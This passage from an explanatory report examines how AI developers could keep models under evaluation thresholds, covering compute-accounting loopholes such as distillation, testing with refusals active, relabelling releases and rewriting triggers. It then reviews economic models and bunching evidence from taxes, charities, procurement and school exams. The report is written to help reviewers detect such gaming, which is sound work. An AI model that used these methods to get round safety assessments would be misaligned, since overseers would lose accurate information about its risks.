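In a hypothetical project, a developer trains a large "teacher" model with 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 1 × 10^24 to generate training data with it. Abandoned trial runs take 2 × 10^24, and training the final model on the teacher's output takes 6 × 10^24. The whole project takes 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the European trigger of 10^25. If the developer reports only the final run, the figure is well below the trigger, though the model is just as capable.

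Training one model on the output of another, called the teacher, is known as *distillation*. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that leaving the teacher out of a compute count opens a "distillation loophole". By their reading, the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 guidelines allow this omission, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines include the teacher's compute. Counts can also be incomplete when there is no trigger to avoid. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 partly learned, according to the paper.

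A developer can also train a model halfway and hand it to a partner company to finish, with each reporting only its own half. Casper and colleagues therefore treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They would exempt free public resources from the count, so a developer could publish a half-trained model and then build on it without counting the earlier training. To address this, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released within, for example, the previous six months.

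Compute can be hard to count even for a developer who isn't trying to game the trigger. Cohere gives the example of systems that combine several separately trained models. Adding up all the models' compute may overstate the system's risk, while counting each model separately may understate it.

Compute is still harder to game than most measures. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, points out that a developer who cuts training compute usually cuts the model's abilities and risks as well. By contrast, a developer can lower a benchmark score without much changing the model's general abilities. Heim also doubts that a developer could hide a large run by spreading it over several cloud providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the trigger is just above the compute used for today's models, the developer would need more than ten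 providers to keep the amount at each one below the trigger.

Heim would count only pre-training compute, partly because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly for different customers. This count omits later improvements, which he estimates can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. A model recorded at 9 × 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. He would allow for these gains when setting the trigger.

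The best evidence for a reviewer is an itemised account. Casper and colleagues propose that developers list each activity, show the calculation and justify every estimate and exemption. Cloud providers' records offer a rougher check. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a customer's total compute use is an upper limit on any single job, so if the total is below the trigger, no single run on that provider's machines can have exceeded it. A higher total doesn't prove that any run exceeded the trigger, but it gives the reviewer a reason to ask what the customer was running.

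### Timing or labelling a release so that no screen is due

Many screens apply only to a new model, a significant change or a move to the next stage of development. A developer can call a much better model an update, screen an early version and then keep training it, or use a model internally for months before calling it released. The name or date doesn't affect what the model can do.

Small updates can add up to a change large enough to trigger an assessment. If the trigger is a fourfold increase in effective compute and each update adds 20%, no single update comes close, but eight together amount to a 4.3-fold increase. The developer would miss this if it compared each version only with the one before. Anthropic's old rule avoided the problem by comparing each model with the last one *assessed*. NVIDIA repeats its assessments when, among other things, a component is "significantly modified",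 so someone has to judge whether a series of small changes has become significant.

Skipping a screen is often reasonable. Two models may differ by a little fine-tuning and behave almost identically, so a second assessment would largely repeat the first. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may therefore want to regulate developers or families of models. But a developer who wants to avoid an assessment can give the same explanation as one who is sensibly saving effort.

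A reviewer can compare the date of the test with the dates of training and first internal use, and check which version the testers had. Early versions are often less capable than the finished model, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to identify the version tested and estimate how far it differs from the one they released. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can also influence when outside assessments happen and what they cover, so using an outside assessor doesn't automatically solve the problem.

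### Measuring with safeguards on

Some triggers concern what a model could do if its safeguards failed. A team that tests the finished product, with its refusals and filters working, will often get a lower score than it would without them. Suppose the trigger is 50% and a model can answer 65 out of 100 questions about a dangerous subject. If it refuses 20 of those 65 and the grader marks refusals as wrong, it scores 45% and falls below the trigger, although a user who gets around the refusals could still get all 65 answers.

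If the safeguards work well, the product is safer than the model without them, but establishing that is the purpose of the full assessment. McCaslin and colleagues note that many existing safeguards are fairly easy to circumvent, and that an attacker may be able to recover even knowledge that developers have trained a model to forget.

Refusals are easy to find in the transcripts. If a report disclosed all 20 refusals in the example, readers could work out that the score might have been as high as 65%. Under the *STREAM* standard, developers also state which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get past them. The standard favours testing with and without safeguards, partly because the version without them doesn't always score higher. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards did better, possibly because the training that removes refusals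 can also damage a model's abilities.

### Rewriting the trigger as it comes near

A developer can also change the trigger instead of the score. It might raise the threshold, replace the benchmark, narrow the definition of a covered model or replace a fixed limit with judgement. The same model that would have needed a full assessment under the old trigger then doesn't need one.

There are good reasons to revise a trigger. Heim explains that better training methods produce more ability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower a compute trigger over time. Raising it may be sensible if society becomes better at defending itself, or if experiments show that a type of model is less dangerous than people feared. Casper and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

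The timing of a rule change is more informative than the change itself. A reviewer can ask whether the developer knew the model's score, or could have predicted it, when the developer changed the rule. They can also apply the old rule to the new model and see whether the outcome differs. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether they chose their cut-off scores before or after running the test.

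These checks depend on dated copies of both versions. In another change-log entry for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded adding the word "frontier" to a commitment covering all future models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It said it did this to match the wording in the earlier model's documentation. The added word narrows the commitment, though this is not evidence of gaming. Readers can judge the change because Anthropic published the old and new wording together.

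### Why a low score needs neither a lie nor a plan

Three of these routes (mild descriptions, weak elicitation and convenient timing) require no false statement. The agent in the NVIDIA example does generate text, the model did score 47% with ordinary prompts, and a company that calls a new version an update may have called every earlier version an update too. These routes become dishonest only when someone claims more for them, for instance that 47% is the best the model can do. The other routes more often conflict with a rule, if one exists. A developer that drops results breaks a requirement to report them all, and one that leaves out the teacher model misstates the total if the rules require including it.

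A case can score just under the trigger without anyone planning it. Safety teams often work under intense time pressure, and experimenters have incentives to report the conditions that favour the result they want, as McCaslin and colleagues describe. A team may search for leaked answers and repeat the test after a worryingly high score, but not check whether a broken tool caused a low one.

If the team retests the model one standard error above the trigger once after each high result and accepts the second score, the model's chance of passing rises from 16% to 29%. Each retest may be justified on its own, but retesting only the high scores creates a bias, even if no one on the team intends it. A reviewer can look for this pattern by comparing how much the team checked high and low results, including whether anyone read the transcripts of the failures.

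## What does theory predict at a known cut-off, and how is manipulation seen in data?

Getting a score under a trigger usually has drawbacks, such as extra staff time, a weaker product or the risk of discovery. A developer that knows the trigger can weigh these drawbacks against what it saves by avoiding the full assessment. Economists' models of the same choice in taxes, credit scores and vehicle tests predict where scores should pile up and where they should be missing.

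### A simple model of the choice

Let x be a case's true score and T the trigger. Any case that reports T or more needs a full assessment. Escaping it is worth B to the developer, counting the price of the assessment, the delay and the risk of an unwelcome finding. Each point by which the developer lowers the reported score costs c. Getting from x to just under T takes about x − T points, so distortion pays when

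c × (x − T) < B, which is the same as x − T < B/c

Every case with a true score between T and T + B/c is therefore reported as just under T. Above that range, distorting the score would cost more than the assessment, and below T there is no assessment to avoid.

Suppose the trigger is 50, avoiding the assessment saves a developer $2 million (B), and lowering the score costs $0.4 million per point (c), which gives a window of five points. A developer whose model has a true score of 53 spends $1.2 million to save $2 million. At a true score of 56, it would have to spend $2.4 million, so it accepts the assessment. The reported scores should show a pile just under 50, nothing between 50 and 55, and the usual spread from 55 upwards, which makes the effective trigger 55.

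The window depends only on the ratio of B to c. Doubling B, the burden of the full assessment, widens the window to ten points, so making the second stage more thorough can weaken the first. Halving c, the cost of distortion, has the same effect. Some distortions, such as choosing a milder description of a product, cost almost nothing however far they move the score, so the window could cover the whole scale.

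The width of the window depends on how costs are structured. If a developer must also spend a fixed $1 million before it can change the score at all, only $1 million of the benefit is left to spend on points, and the window shrinks to two and a half points. If each point costs more than the last, so that the total cost rises with the square of the distance, quadrupling B only doubles the window.

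Real developers differ in their costs, some would never distort a score, and few can hit an exact number. The data are therefore more likely to show a shortage of scores just above the trigger and an excess just below it than an empty gap. The model applies equally well to avoidance, where c is the cost of actually making the case less capable. Without measured values of B and c, the model gives the shape of the response but not its size.

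### Audit cut-offs in taxation

The best-known defence of cut-offs comes from taxation. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports an income below a set level and nobody who reports more. In their model, cut-off rules never did worse than random ones and could do better. With lump-sum taxes and fines, cut-off rules were also the cheapest way to obtain truthful reports.

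If the cut-off is $30,000, a person who earns $80,000 but reports $20,000 is certain to be audited. Reporting $31,000 avoids an audit, but it saves no tax if everyone above the cut-off owes the same lump sum. Under a proportional tax, this person and everyone else above the cut-off would want to report exactly $30,000, so they would all pay the same amount. This is presumably why the working-paper version finds that the two kinds of tax have equivalent consequences.

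This works only if the tax authority carries out the audits it has promised. Engineering & Science (1986), Caltech's magazine, explained that under such a scheme the authority audits only people who have no incentive to lie, so the audits bring in no extra revenue. Without them, though, people with high incomes would start to report low ones.

The tax authority audits people who report low incomes, which is what a cheat would report. A risk screen instead exempts developers who report low scores, although a cheat would report those too, and sends high scores to full assessment. Reinganum and Wilde's result therefore does not support screens of this kind. The closer parallel would be to assess the cases with the lowest scores, but that would give up most of the saving.

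### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied a decision-maker who uses a score to judge people's underlying quality. In their model, the score has two parts:

observed score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is the weight the decision-maker gives the score, and m is how easily people can manipulate the score. A larger weight makes manipulation more worthwhile. Because people differ in gaming ability, the decision-maker can't tell how much of a high score is due to manipulation.

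In the paper's numerical example, m is 1, and natural scores and gaming ability have equal variance and are independent. A decision-maker who ignored manipulation would give the score a weight of 1. People would respond by gaming the score, and the new data would justify a smaller weight. After repeated adjustment, the weight would settle at about 0.68, where it fits the data people produce in response to it.

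The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59. At that weight, people manipulate less, and the data become informative enough to justify a weight of about 0.74. The decision-maker has to commit not to use that higher weight, because manipulation would increase again. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the average squared error by about 9%, according to the paper's formula. The naive weight of 1 does no better than ignoring the score.

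The gain arises because 0.68 already fits the existing data best. A slightly different weight is therefore almost as accurate, while any reduction in the weight makes people manipulate less.

Several assumptions limit the result. If everybody had the same gaming ability, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information. If gaming ability were itself valuable, as skill at studying for a test might be, the best weight could be higher than the settled one. Frankel and Kartik also consider only linear rules, in which each extra point has the same effect. A trigger has no effect until the score reaches the cut-off, where the whole burden B applies.

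The simple model still gives a similar result. If the burden of assessment rose gradually from zero to $2 million over 20 points, instead of jumping at 50, each point of distortion would save $0.1 million and cost $0.4 million, so nobody would distort their score. In that model, spreading the rise over anything longer than the five-point window is enough to remove the incentive. NVIDIA's scale has one small step of this kind, the extra documentation due at a score of 3.

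Frankel and Kartik also suggest giving less weight to the measures that people can manipulate most easily. A credit score, for example, might rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using this month. The same reasoning would favour training compute over benchmark scores, if Heim is right that compute is harder to game. But compute is also a cruder guide to danger, so the choice isn't obvious.

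### Designing a test that people will falsify

A designer can plan for manipulation instead of trying to stop it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses vehicle emissions as its main example. Car manufacturers do most of the testing, and the EPA audits the data and repeats some tests. Some manufacturers have installed software that lowers emissions only during tests.

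In the model, the regulator wants to approve all compliant cars and reject the rest. It publishes the test and commits to it. The manufacturer then decides whether to secretly falsify the car's result, at a cost that rises with the distance between the true result and the false one. The best test sets a pass mark stricter than the standard the regulator cares about, and manufacturers of compliant cars falsify their results to reach it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it helps separate compliant cars from non-compliant ones.

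In an invented example, cars score from −10 to 10 and comply at 0 or above. If falsifying one point costs a quarter of what approval is worth, a manufacturer will pay for at most four points, so the regulator sets the pass mark at 4. A manufacturer can just afford to raise a car from 0 to 4 and can easily raise one from 2, but a car at −1 would need five points, so its manufacturer doesn't try. Every compliant car therefore passes and every other car fails. The regulator has used the window B/c, here four points, as a safety margin.

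This is harder when falsification is cheaper. If a point costs only a fifteenth of the value of approval, the window is 15 points wide and no pass mark on the scale is strict enough. The regulator then does best by setting the highest mark, 10, and giving some non-compliant cars a chance of approval so that their makers have no reason to cheat. The maker of a car at −2 would have to add 12 points, which would cost 80% of the value of approval and leave a net gain of 20%, the same as a 20% chance of approval without cheating.

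If falsification becomes cheaper still, the regulator also has to reject some compliant cars. If falsification costs nothing, a test can be informative only if the regulator has some way to detect it. Detection helps most when falsification is cheap, but a test needs more than two possible results to benefit from it, so that a suspicious pass can count for less than a clean one. Most of the AI screens described earlier only sort models into those that need more assessment and those that don't.

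*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a case with two attributes and two tests, where even qualified people have to make an effort to pass. The argument for stricter pass marks therefore isn't limited to a single measure, but it does require the designer to know roughly what falsification costs. A regulator that underestimates the window will set the mark too low.

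Uncomfortably, honest developers with safe products are also expected to distort their scores under this design, and a developer that refuses fails a test it should have passed. In AI, the consequence is a full assessment the model didn't need, which is much milder than losing the right to sell a car.

### Passing several tests in turn

Microsoft repeats its benchmarks at several points in a model's life, so a developer in its position would have to stay under the trigger each time. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) shows that passing tests one after another can take less effort than passing them all at once, because a candidate no longer has to meet a test's requirements after passing it.

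In the worked example, a candidate has two features, a and b, which both start at 0. The first test requires 4b − 3a to be at least 1, and the second requires a to be at least 1. Raising a therefore helps the candidate pass the second test but makes the first harder to pass. The cost is the straight-line distance the candidate moves.

If both tests happen together, the smallest change that passes both is to a = 1, b = 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the candidate can raise b to ¼, pass the first test, and then raise a to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this a "zig-zag" strategy. Its total distance is 1.25, about 12% less.

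The saving can be far larger when the two tests reward sharply conflicting changes. In a second example, a candidate passes both tests in turn at a total cost of 3, while the cost of passing both at once can be arbitrarily high, depending on how the designer sets the pass boundaries. A similar situation could arise for a language model if one test penalised harmful answers and another penalised refusals. A developer could submit a very cautious version to the first test and a very compliant one to the second, although no single version would pass both. Running both tests on the same fixed version would prevent this.

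The order of the tests makes no difference when they are monotone, meaning that raising any feature never turns a pass into a fail. A change that helps pass one test then never undoes progress on another. Many capability tests may be close to monotone, since a model that is weaker overall will usually do worse on all of them.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the tests are linear, that candidates know them exactly and that manipulation never improves anyone's real quality. If the designer knows the most that any candidate can spend on manipulation, the designer can raise every pass mark by that amount. No unqualified candidate then gets through, and no other rule that achieves this accepts more qualified candidates. Qualified candidates who can spend less may still fail, and they may simply be poorer.

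All of these designs except the settled weight of 0.68 rely on someone keeping to a rule after it becomes inconvenient. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) examine what happens without that commitment. An employer tests a worker on probation, and a bad worker can see each test before deciding whether to fake a good result. The need to deter faking limits how intensively the employer can test. The employer either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides immediately and may be wrong. An employer who could commit would keep the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain about the worker. An AI developer that can rewrite its own trigger is in the position of the employer who cannot commit.

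### Looking for a jump in the data

If scores pile up just under a trigger and are scarce just over it, people have probably responded to the trigger. McCrary (2007) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. He illustrates it with a medical trial in which patients learn that one waiting room gets the drug and the other gets a placebo. If the first room is unusually crowded, that is evidence that patients switched rooms, even if nobody saw them do it.

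The test begins with a histogram of the scores in narrow bins, none of which may straddle the trigger. The analyst then fits smooth lines to the bins on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the trigger, and reads off the two heights at the trigger itself:

size of the jump = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If the lines meet at the cut-off, the jump is zero. If the height is 20 cases per point just below the cut-off and 10 just above, the jump is ln(10/20), or about −0.69. Dividing the jump by its standard error indicates whether the jump is larger than chance would normally produce.

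McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can easily control the exact vote share, and found no jump at 50%. He found strong evidence of a jump in votes on bills inside the House, where members can bargain and see each other's votes.

The result depends partly on the width of the bins. *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) removes that choice by estimating the curve's height on each side of the trigger from the running total of cases up to each score. One version of the test treats the two sides as unrelated. Another assumes that the curve has the same shape on both sides apart from the jump, which makes real manipulation easier to detect if the assumption is true. Both versions need enough cases close to the trigger, and the analyst or the software still has to choose how far from it to look.

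### Estimating how many cases moved

A density test detects a jump, and a *bunching estimate* also counts the cases that moved. Development Impact's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide on a World Bank blog, describes two steps. The analyst first identifies the range around the trigger where scores look distorted, by eye or with a formal method. They then fit a smooth curve to the scores outside that range and extend it across the gap to estimate what the distribution would have been without manipulation.

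The following counts are invented, with a trigger at 50. A straight line fitted to the four outer rows gives the expected numbers.

| Score | Observed cases | Expected from the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 45–49 | 58 | 40 | +18 |
| 50–54 | 13 | 30 | −17 |
| 55–59 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| 60–64 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| 35–39 | 61 | 60 | +1 |

There are 18 more cases than expected just under the trigger and 17 fewer just over it. The two numbers should nearly match if cases moved from one side to the other, and they do. About 17 of the 30 cases expected between 50 and 54, or 57%, appear to have moved. In the simple model all 30 would have moved, so the people responsible for the other 13 may have found it harder or more expensive to lower the scores, not known how, or chosen to be honest.

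The width of the dent also helps analysts estimate the incentive. If cases are missing at scores up to 55 but not above, B/c is about five points. If the full assessment costs $2 million, an analyst can then infer that distortion costs about $0.4 million a point. Economists use bunching in a similar way to estimate how strongly people respond to taxes.

The estimate assumes that cases move in only one direction and stay fairly close to the trigger, and that the undistorted curve is smooth. Development Impact considers the smoothness assumption potentially the stronger one, since nobody can observe the undistorted curve. Critics object that researchers often leave it unstated. A careful analyst therefore repeats the estimate with different curves and ranges, and gives little weight to a result that changes a great deal.

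### When the data mislead

Bunching can occur without manipulation. People like round numbers, and legislators and companies often put triggers at them, so reported scores may cluster near 50% or 10^25 operations for that reason alone. An analyst can check whether scores also cluster at round numbers that have no trigger, or whether the cluster moves when the trigger does. Scores from short tests also come in steps. On a test with 40 questions, each answer is worth 2.5 points, and the gap between two possible scores can look like a missing group. Cattaneo and colleagues point to a separate statistical test for scores that come in steps.

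Even a real response to the trigger may be avoidance, which produces the same pattern in the reported figures as gaming. Telling the two apart requires another measurement of the same cases, such as the individual employee records that IPP used for French firms.

Manipulation can also go undetected. McCrary's test may miss it if some people push scores down across the trigger while others push scores up, since the movements can cancel out. This could happen with AI benchmarks, because a developer may want a low score for a safety screen and a high one for advertising. People with only rough control over a score may spread their cases out instead of piling them up near the trigger. A developer that uses weak elicitation on every model might lower all its scores by 20 points, which would shift the whole curve but leave it smooth at the trigger.

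A test that finds no manipulation is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, especially when there is little data. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, objects that researchers routinely treat a statistically insignificant jump as proof of no manipulation. Suppose the estimated height just above a cut-off is 1.1 times the height just below it, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.7. The result is not significant, but the data are compatible with a jump of 50% or more.

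Fitzgerald recommends an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states the largest jump that would be too small to matter, and claims that manipulation is negligible only if the whole interval lies inside that limit. In the example, a limit of 50% either way would mean ratios between 0.67 and 1.5, and the interval goes beyond 1.5. A researcher who wants to find no manipulation needs more data under this test, whereas having less data helps them under the usual one.

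Fitzgerald applied this to 45 tests from 36 published studies. In over 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% upward jump at the cut-off. He concludes that meaningful manipulation is still widespread in this research, but a test can fail to rule out a jump even when there is none. His estimate of an average jump equivalent to a 26% increase is more direct evidence, although causes other than manipulation could contribute to it.

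These methods need far more cases than most AI developers could supply. In the table, 71 cases fall within five points of the trigger, and the line predicts that four in seven of them will be below it. By chance, 58 or more would fall below it less than once in 10,000 times. With a tenth of the data, about 21 cases in all, the same pattern would be roughly six cases just under the trigger and one just over it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. For a developer with a few dozen models, a reviewer will probably learn more from each model's test logs and dated records than from the distribution of scores.

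## What has been found in other fields that screen in stages?

A bunching test checks whether cases pile up on the convenient side of a known threshold. Few AI developers have enough models for such a test, but tax authorities, stock-market regulators and school systems hold records on many thousands of cases, which researchers have searched for bunching. The effect ranges from almost nothing to more than 40% of the cases close to the threshold, and its size depends surprisingly little on how much money is at stake.

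### Charities that report their own revenue

Until July 2014, New York charities that raised money from the public had to pay an independent accountant to review their financial statements once annual revenue reached $100,000, and to audit them once it reached $250,000. A reviewer checks that the statements look right but doesn't test them enough to judge the risk of fraud, while an auditor gives an opinion on whether they are a fair picture of the charity's finances. The charity's own revenue figure therefore determined how closely an outsider examined its accounts.

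*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds* (St.Clair, 2016) uses the federal returns of 30,841 New York charities and 396,836 charities in other states from 2005 to 2012. It compares the New York figures with a fitted curve and with the other states' figures, scaled down to New York's size.

At $100,000, the two methods gave almost the same result. The excess just under the trigger was 0.43% of the New York sample, or about 440 charities, and the shortage just above it was 0.38% by the fitted curve. At $250,000, the excess was 0.18%. These percentages are small because most charities were far from either trigger. Between $90,000 and $100,000, St.Clair's figures imply roughly a fifth more charities than expected. A preference for round numbers can't explain this, since charities in the other states did not cluster at $100,000.

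Counting charities this way can mislead when the same ones face the trigger year after year, or when some drop out of the data. St.Clair therefore prefers a second set of estimates, based on how much each charity grew from one year to the next, which are lower. In these estimates, the average charity near $100,000 reported $1,276 less revenue than it otherwise would have, compared with $1,983 in the first set. Near $250,000, the reduction was $1,374, compared with $2,590. One New York accounting firm charged at least $4,500 for a review and $8,000 for an audit, so the average reduction was well below the accountant's fee. But the average includes many charities that did not respond to the trigger, and those that did may have reduced their reported revenue by much more.

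It is less clear what the charities did. They may have turned money away, which is avoidance, or left it off the form, which is gaming. They may also have pushed income into the following year. In that case, charities just under the trigger should have grown unusually fast the year after, so St.Clair compared their growth with that of charities just above it. Charities just under the $100,000 trigger grew about 4% faster and those just under the $250,000 trigger about 1% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

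St.Clair found no clear evidence of delayed income, but he could easily have missed it. If one in six charities just under $100,000 had moved $5,000 into the next year, the group's average growth would have risen by less than two percentage points, which is smaller than the estimate's standard error of 2.7 points.

Some charities seem to have stopped reporting altogether. Those on course to reach $100,000 the next year were one percentage point more likely to disappear from the federal data than expected from the pattern in other states. Counting only the charities bunched just below the threshold would have missed them. At $250,000 the effect was small and not statistically significant.

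### Companies near the $75 million line

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to the quality of a company's internal financial controls. Regulators temporarily exempted companies whose *public float* (the market value of the shares held by outsiders) was below $75 million, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010.

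Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the float from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He found no bunching at $75 million before the Act. From 2003 to 2015, he counted 1,272 reports with a float between $66 million and $75 million, about 13% more than the 1,121 his curve predicted. If every company had responded to the threshold, this would mean companies were willing to cut their float by up to about $1.2 million to stay under it.

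Nearly all of the bunching came between 2003 and 2009. From 2010 to 2015 there was almost none.

Companies did not bunch at $75 million before the Act, though it was just as round a number then. Dharmapala also checked for earlier bunching at $57 million, the inflation-adjusted equivalent, and found none. Something about the new rules evidently made companies care about the threshold for a few years.

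According to the accounting research that Dharmapala summarises, companies lowered their float in several ways. Insiders bought shares, and companies invested less and paid out more to shareholders. Companies had to measure their float at the end of the second quarter of the financial year, and some released bad news during that quarter. Gao's 2016 study of 716 companies found that those likely to face higher compliance costs also counted more of their shareholders as insiders. Of these methods, relabelling shareholders is gaming and investing less is avoidance.

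Dharmapala tentatively interprets the modest bunching as a sign that the rules cost little to follow. He is cautious because the response in the earlier model depends on the benefit relative to the cost of distortion, and he cannot observe the cost of managing the float. The accounting research suggests that this cost was not prohibitive.

Changes in share price also limit how precisely a company can control its float. A company with a float of $76 million would drop below the threshold if its share price fell by less than 2%, and a rise of the same size can push a company back over after a year of careful management. Some companies that tried to stay under the threshold will have ended up above it, and others will have landed below it by luck, which makes the cluster just below the threshold less distinct.

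The disappearance of the bunching after 2010 is harder to explain, because the permanent exemption should have made it more valuable to stay small. Perhaps auditors' attestations had become cheaper, or investors had come to value them, or the most reluctant companies had already left the stock market and so dropped out of the data. The bunching estimate alone is consistent with all three explanations. A regulator who had measured the response only in the first few years would have greatly overestimated it for later years.

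### Public buyers who estimate their own contracts

Before a public authority buys a road or a computer system, it estimates the cost. If the estimate reaches a set value, stricter rules on competition apply, so an official who wants to choose the supplier has a reason to keep the estimate low.

Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, ran density tests on authorities in the European Union and found that 10–13% of those tested had a high probability of bunching their estimates just under the thresholds. These authorities were also much less likely to use competitive procedures, and their contracts below the threshold cost 18–28% more on average than those of other authorities.

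Testing many authorities at the usual 5% significance level would flag about one in twenty of the innocent ones, so chance could account for a good part of the 10–13%, though probably not all of it. The price difference may also not be entirely due to the lack of competition. An authority that manipulates its estimates may be a poor buyer in other ways, and might have overpaid even after an open tender.

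The consequences look rather different in Italian data. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) studied public works commissioned by about 10,000 administrations between 2000 and 2005. Below €300,000, and again below €200,000, an administration could more easily hold a restricted auction, in which only invited firms could bid. An engineer on the administration's own staff estimated the value of the works from a list of standard costs, so the administration could choose the figure quite precisely.

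Coviello and colleagues found substantial bunching under both lines by administrations with government-appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, but not by municipalities and provinces, whose leaders were elected. The researchers suggest that elected officials feared a scandal if someone noticed a doctored estimate, although elected and appointed bodies also differ in many other ways.

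Manipulation led to fewer bidders, and its effect on the winning bidder's discount differed between the two thresholds. But the works finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and the winning firms were less likely to be at financial risk. The same suppliers also won repeatedly. A 2006 reform moved the thresholds, which allowed a check on these results. Manipulation declined and the outcomes got worse, especially for the appointed administrations.

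Coviello and colleagues conclude that appointed officials were mostly getting around excessively strict rules to hire contractors they trusted. They don't rule out corruption. In their theoretical model, prices and quality are both higher whether an official takes a bribe from a good contractor or simply prefers a good contractor.

Earlier research on the Czech Republic and Hungary found mainly harm, in the form of higher prices and contracts for anonymous or politically connected firms. That research had no data on delays and overruns, so it could not have shown the benefits found in Italy. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found substantial bunching of US federal contracts at a similar threshold. The contracts that received more scrutiny performed worse afterwards, and the extra rules discouraged some purchases altogether.

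The damage from gaming therefore depends on how much good the second stage does. If the full procedure mostly causes delay, people who avoid it may do little harm and perhaps some good. This is somewhat reassuring for an official buying road repairs, who can see within a year or two whether a road was late. It is much less reassuring for someone screening for rare disasters, who may never learn what a skipped assessment would have found.

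### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

New York's school-leaving exams provide the best evidence on who manipulates scores and what makes them stop. To graduate, students have to pass Regents examinations in five core subjects. In the early 2000s, they needed at least 55 out of 100 in each subject for the most basic diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one. A student who falls short has to retake the exam and may have to repeat the course. The pass mark works like a threshold that triggers further assessment, except that students avoid it by scoring high rather than low.

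Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions. In mathematics and science, state guidelines required a second marking of every paper that scored between 60 and 64, and principals could order one for scores from 50 to 54. Papers that had only just passed did not need a second marking, so the checking was one-sided in the way described earlier.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied a main sample of 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They estimated, by comparing the scores with a smooth curve, that teachers had raised 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have been just under a pass mark. The raised scores made up nearly 6% of all the exams. The study also made use of reforms that later ended the practice.

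If the second marking had only corrected genuine mistakes, it would have moved some scores down as well as up, and carried some of them well past the pass mark. But in mathematics and science, where a teacher could add a single point, nearly all of the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a paper at 61 needed one extra mark to pass and a paper at 60 needed two. Teachers seem to have been less willing to add two marks. Tests for younger pupils in the same city, which the state marked centrally, had no jump at their pass marks.

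The June 2001 chemistry exam consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, yet its scores still jumped at 55 and 65, though clearly less than in comparable exams with open questions. Teachers apparently found it harder to justify changing a multiple-choice answer, but some still did it.

The practice was widespread. When schools are ranked by how often teachers raised scores just short of a pass mark, teachers at the tenth-percentile school raised about 24% of them and those at the ninetieth-percentile school about 56%. The practice also depended on which teachers did the marking. Schools that raised many scores in one history exam usually did so in the other, which much the same teachers probably marked, but most other pairs of subjects were only weakly linked. The habit tended to persist in a subject when its teachers stayed, with little sign of it carrying over once all of them had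 left.

Dee and colleagues then tested whether formal incentives led teachers to raise scores that fell just short of a pass mark, and found little evidence that they did. The table compares the share of these scores that teachers raised under stronger and weaker formal incentives.

| Comparison | Weaker incentive | Stronger incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after schools faced penalties and grades based on results | 60.0% | 42.4% |
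| Schools that had met or missed federal targets | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Schools with a city grade of A or B, or of D or F | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| Schools outside or inside an experiment with bonuses for results | 44.2% | 41.3% |

The figures on the right are not clearly higher, as they should be if the teachers had been protecting their schools or their pay. The comparison over time is the least reliable, because much else changed between 2001 and 2010. The bonus experiment is the most convincing, because schools were chosen at random to take part. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers were trying to help students they knew. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other motives, but teachers were also less likely to raise the score of a student with a poor behaviour record, which suggests that they had particular students in mind.

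Two procedural changes ended the manipulation. In 2011, the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that were just short of a pass, and manipulation fell by about 80%. Teachers still marked their own school's papers and knew the pass marks; the only difference was that they no longer had an official occasion to go back to a failed paper and look for another point. In 2012, teachers from other schools began marking the papers at a few central sites, and the remaining manipulation disappeared.

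Having a teacher raise their score over the line made students about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate. It also made them about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for an advanced diploma, probably because some of them moved on without having learned the basics. Those students are the closest thing in the data to a miss, since another round of teaching and testing would have served them better.

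### Drug trials that continue only after good results

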